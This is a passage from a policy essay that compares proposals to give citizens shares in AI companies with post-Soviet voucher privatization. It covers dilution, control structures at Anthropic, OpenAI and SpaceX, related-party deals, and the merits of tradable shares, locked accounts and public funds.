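Many companies privatized through vouchers were losing customers, and their managers could get rich faster by stripping the companies' assets than by fixing the business. AI companies are growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow at positive $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. People who expect much larger profits later have less reason to loot a company now.

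But growing companies also issue a lot of new shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so it may well sell more shares.

A fixed public stake would therefore shrink as a percentage. The table shows a fund that starts with 5 percent of a company worth $100 billion. In each of four funding rounds, new investors get 15 percent of the enlarged company, so each existing owner's percentage falls to 85 percent of its previous level. The company's value changes only by the cash the investors pay in.

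| Round | New cash | Company's value | Fund's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $100.0 billion | 5.0% | $5 billion |
| 1 | $17.6 billion | $117.6 billion | 4.3% | $5 billion |
| 2 | $20.8 billion | $138.4 billion | 3.6% | $5 billion |
| 3 | $24.4 billion | $162.8 billion | 3.1% | $5 billion |
| 4 | $28.7 billion | $191.6 billion | 2.6% | $5 billion |

The fund's percentage stake falls by almost half, which reduces its voting power, but it loses no money because the new investors pay a fair price. A falling percentage is therefore poor evidence that anybody has cheated the public. Judging that requires knowing what the new investors paid.

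### A market price from the start

In 1993 hardly anyone could tell what a Russian factory was worth. Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83, and they began trading at $111.50. They closed the first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), and the second day at $88.91.

When shares have a public price, a family that needs to sell quickly can get about as much as a patient investor would. It doesn't have to accept a manager's private offer, as many Russian workers did. This is a large improvement, although a price that falls by a fifth in two days is only a rough guide to what a company will earn over decades. Shares in an unlisted AI company would have no public price at all.

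Even when shares have a market price, a company can also sell new ones below it. At the first day's close, the shares that Anthropic had sold for $81.3 billion were worth about $95 billion, a gain of about $14 billion for the buyers, largely at the older owners' expense. By the next evening, that gain had fallen to about $6 billion. Such discounts are common when companies list, and the company had set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for ordinary investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). But a citizen who had received shares earlier would have paid part of the discount.

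### Owners and users in different countries

Voucher programs mostly gave companies to the people of the country where those companies operated. AI companies have users and may replace workers all over the world, but the largest ones outside China are American, so the voucher model is much harder to copy for people elsewhere.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the United States as a country that hosts the owners of AI, and Britain or the European Union as places that pay them rent. It concludes that the two kinds of country need almost opposite policies. The results hold only within that model, but the basic problem doesn't depend on it, since Britain can't order a Californian company to hand over half its shares.

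A country could, however, charge companies for access to its customers. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman (2025) under which large companies would contribute part of their value to a public fund, and every citizen would get an equal "supershare" in it. The contribution could depend on a company's sales in the country, so the company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. The US government might retaliate, since it was displeased even when Norway's fund sold its shares in Caterpillar.

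### Families that need to sell

Losing a wage makes people sell their shares, even when securities law is good and nobody cheats them. If 7 percent of the remaining holders sell each year, 48 percent are left after ten years (0.93¹⁰).

Assuming that 7 percent of shareholders sell each year is mild, given that British Aerospace lost more than 80 percent of its shareholders within a year. If 7 percent of the remaining holders sold each year for five years, and then 20 percent did because AI was taking jobs, only 23 percent of the original holders would be left after ten years. The first to sell would often be people who had lost their wages and most needed a lasting income from capital.

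People who sold their AI shares would probably get a better price than the Russians did. In Russia, wages and the value of factory shares collapsed together. AI shares should be worth most when AI is replacing many workers, provided that the AI companies keep the profits. But the money from a small stake wouldn't last long. Even if every large AI company gave up 5 percent of its shares, each American would get shares worth about $2,100, which might cover a month or two of rent.

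### Who controls the AI companies

Voucher holders lost control to people who bought up shares or votes. At three leading AI companies, other people would already have control before citizens received anything.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX, which owns xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Class A, one vote each | One type of stock | Class A, one vote each |
| Nonvoting shares | Class N, mainly for business partners | None in the company's description | Class C, authorized but not yet issued |
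| Source of control | One founders' share, plus a trust's Class T shares | Special rights of a nonprofit | Class B, ten votes each |
| Who picks the directors | The trust picks four of seven, the founders' share decides the other three | The nonprofit picks all of them | Class B holders pick at least 51 percent, all voting shares together pick the rest |

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board through its own class of shares. Public shareholders therefore couldn't elect a single director even if they all voted together. Employees hold another class of shares with limited votes, and Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can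 overrule the trust.

OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can replace any director at any time. In October 2025 the foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would dilute every other shareholder, including any public fund.

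SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Elon Musk's share of the votes before the listing at 85.1 percent. That figure includes options and 1.3 billion shares that he could vote but had not yet earned. A letter from fund overseers, quoted in Fortune (2026), said he had 79 percent of the votes and 42 percent of the equity. Only Class B holders can remove him from his posts, and he owns most of Class B, so no one can remove him without his votes.

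Because these shares can't deliver control, nobody needs to trick citizens out of them. But citizens can't use them to get rid of bad management either. At Anthropic and OpenAI, directors must also weigh the public benefit against profit. That may be good for citizens as people who have to live with AI, but it may reduce their dividends.

### Moving value between companies

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled all three. A citizen with a few shares in xAI would have had to accept the terms that companies under the same control had agreed on.

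The terms may have been fair, but a founder can gain from an overpayment if he owns a larger share of the company being bought than of the buyer. Suppose he owns 40 percent of the buyer and 70 percent of the other company, and the buyer pays $10 billion too much. He loses $4 billion on his stake in the buyer and gains $7 billion on his stake in the other company. A public fund that owns 5 percent of the buyer loses $500 million. If the fund owned 5 percent of both companies, its loss and gain would cancel out.

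Ordinary contracts can also move value out of a company. SpaceX discloses that xAI bought $506 million of goods and services in 2025 from Tesla, of which Musk owns about 20 percent. It also discloses that an xAI subsidiary will pay about $20.2 billion under three leases for computing equipment from Valor, an investment firm run by one of SpaceX's directors. These prices may be normal, but an extra 5 percent on the leases would be worth about $1 billion to Valor.

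Czech fund members learned of such deals years later, if at all. SpaceX publishes them, and only audit committee members with no interest in the outcome will review new ones. These measures offer real protection, although Musk's votes also decide who sits on the board. Sanders's bill would go further by separating AI companies from their owners' other businesses.

### Favors for stakes

In Russia, bankers who had received company shares through the loans-for-shares program had a reason to keep Yeltsin in office. With AI, companies might instead give shares to a government that can reward them. The US government already owns stakes in dozens of private companies.

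Owners who give away shares can end up richer if the government favors their company in return. Suppose OpenAI's owners gave away 5 percent of the company at its March value of about $852 billion. If the government responded with contracts or lighter rules that raised the company's value by 10 percent, the owners' remaining 95 percent would be worth $890 billion, $38 billion more than they had before the gift. Citizens would have a stake worth $47 billion, but they might also face higher prices, less competition or weaker safety rules as a result.

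A law that applied to every company on the same terms would leave less room for such bargains than separate negotiations would.

### Testing three designs

A government could give people AI shares they can sell, put a broad index fund in locked personal accounts, or hold AI shares in a public fund. Each design protects against different risks.

| Danger | Tradable personal AI shares | Locked accounts in a broad index | Public fund holding AI shares |
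|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Weak: half the holders may be gone in ten years | Strong until the lock ends | Citizens can't sell, but the government might |
| Self-dealing | Weak: no influence, and few companies | Fair: no influence, but a small loss from any one company | Fair with a small stake, strong with half of the votes |
| Dilution | Fair where new shares sell near the market price | Fair for the same reason | Strong if companies must top up the stake, otherwise fair |
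| Political change | Strong at first, weaker as people sell | Fairly strong for money already in accounts | Weak for the payout |

**Tradable shares** would be hard to confiscate, because the US Constitution requires compensation and millions of owners would complain. But people who sell their shares lose their reason to defend everyone else's dividends. If half of the holders sell within ten years, both the political and the economic protection shrink. SpaceX's shareholders also have no right to buy new shares before outsiders do, so a small owner would depend on the company selling new shares at a fair price.

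**Locked accounts** limit the damage from any one company. If an AI company makes up 3 percent of the index and its controllers strip out half of its value, the account loses 1.5 percent. Congress could still remove the lock, since it would face strong pressure to open the accounts in a deep recession. The lock would be easier to defend if the accounts paid dividends in cash, giving families without wages some income. Governments can also stop making new deposits. The existing children's accounts offer the $1,000 deposit only for births up to 2028.

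**A public fund** can include adults and children not yet born, and it doesn't depend on poor families resisting the urge to sell. How well it protects against insiders depends on the size of its stake. A 5 percent stake in Anthropic wouldn't be enough to elect anyone to the board. Sanders's bill would give the fund half of every share class, including half of the trust's shares and presumably half of the founders' special votes, so the fund could probably block any board candidate. But politicians can easily cut a payout while leaving the fund intact, as they have with Alaska's dividend.

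The locked account seems the safest option for someone who gets one, mainly because it doesn't depend on an honest founder or on a legislature being generous every year. The public fund is more promising for reaching everyone, but its payout would need much stronger legal protection than Alaska's has.

### AI companies alone or the whole market?

Shares in AI developers insure a family against lost wages only if the developers keep the profits from AI. The table compares $1,000 invested in AI developers with $1,000 spread across a market in which they make up a tenth of the value. In the first scenario, the developers' value rises tenfold and nothing else changes. In the second, competition halves the developers' value, while the rest of the market triples in value because chip makers and other companies benefit from cheap AI.

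| | Developers keep the profits | Other companies get them |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in AI developers | $10,000 | $500 |
| $1,000 in the whole market | $1,900 | $2,750 |

A family might lose its wages in both cases. With developers' shares alone, it could lose half of its investment as well.

Growiec and colleagues give a reason to expect both outcomes in turn. The part of income that goes to AI software may rise sharply for a while, then shrink as computing hardware and robots become the scarce input. Developers' shares could therefore pay off when the first workers lose their jobs but disappoint later, when far more people depend on capital. The model doesn't include dates, so nobody can use it to decide when to sell.

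A fund that holds many AI companies and nothing else is also less diversified than it looks, because the companies own, supply and finance each other. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, supplies it and may provide it with more financing. If demand for AI fell sharply, many of them would suffer together.

The whole market, preferably including foreign companies, therefore seems the better long-term holding. A government may still find it easier to collect shares from AI companies than from all companies. It could gradually exchange those shares for a broad portfolio, much as Norway turned oil revenue into shares in thousands of companies. Selling slowly would avoid pushing the price down, and as its stake shrank, the government would have less reason to protect particular AI companies from regulation.

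### Who should vote?

Voting rights hardly matter for a small stake. At Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, no 5 percent holder could win a contested board election. Citizens would lose very little by holding nonvoting shares, which would keep politicians from using the votes to bargain with the companies.

When half of the votes are at stake, it matters a great deal who casts them, and every option puts somebody between citizens and the company. A World Bank paper describes voucher privatization as almost "pathological" in its reliance on long chains of people acting for one another. Sanders's fund would also have a long chain, in which citizens elect politicians, politicians choose commissioners, commissioners choose directors, and directors supervise managers. A failure at any step could leave citizens without influence.

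Anthropic's trust has a shorter chain of control but is less accountable to the public. Its trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. This keeps politicians out, but citizens have no way to replace a trustee who neglects their interests. Norway's central bank, which publishes its voting principles, is a more reassuring model for a fund with small stakes.

Trammell and Ho mention a narrower option, ownership structures in which minority shareholders could veto certain changes in company policy. A public fund could have a veto over deals with a founder's other companies, new classes of shares, and sales of new shares well below the market price, but no other vote. It could then block some of the main ways insiders took value from voucher holders, without letting a commission run the AI industry. But the companies would have to write the veto into their charters,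 and the people who control those charters would be giving up some of their power.
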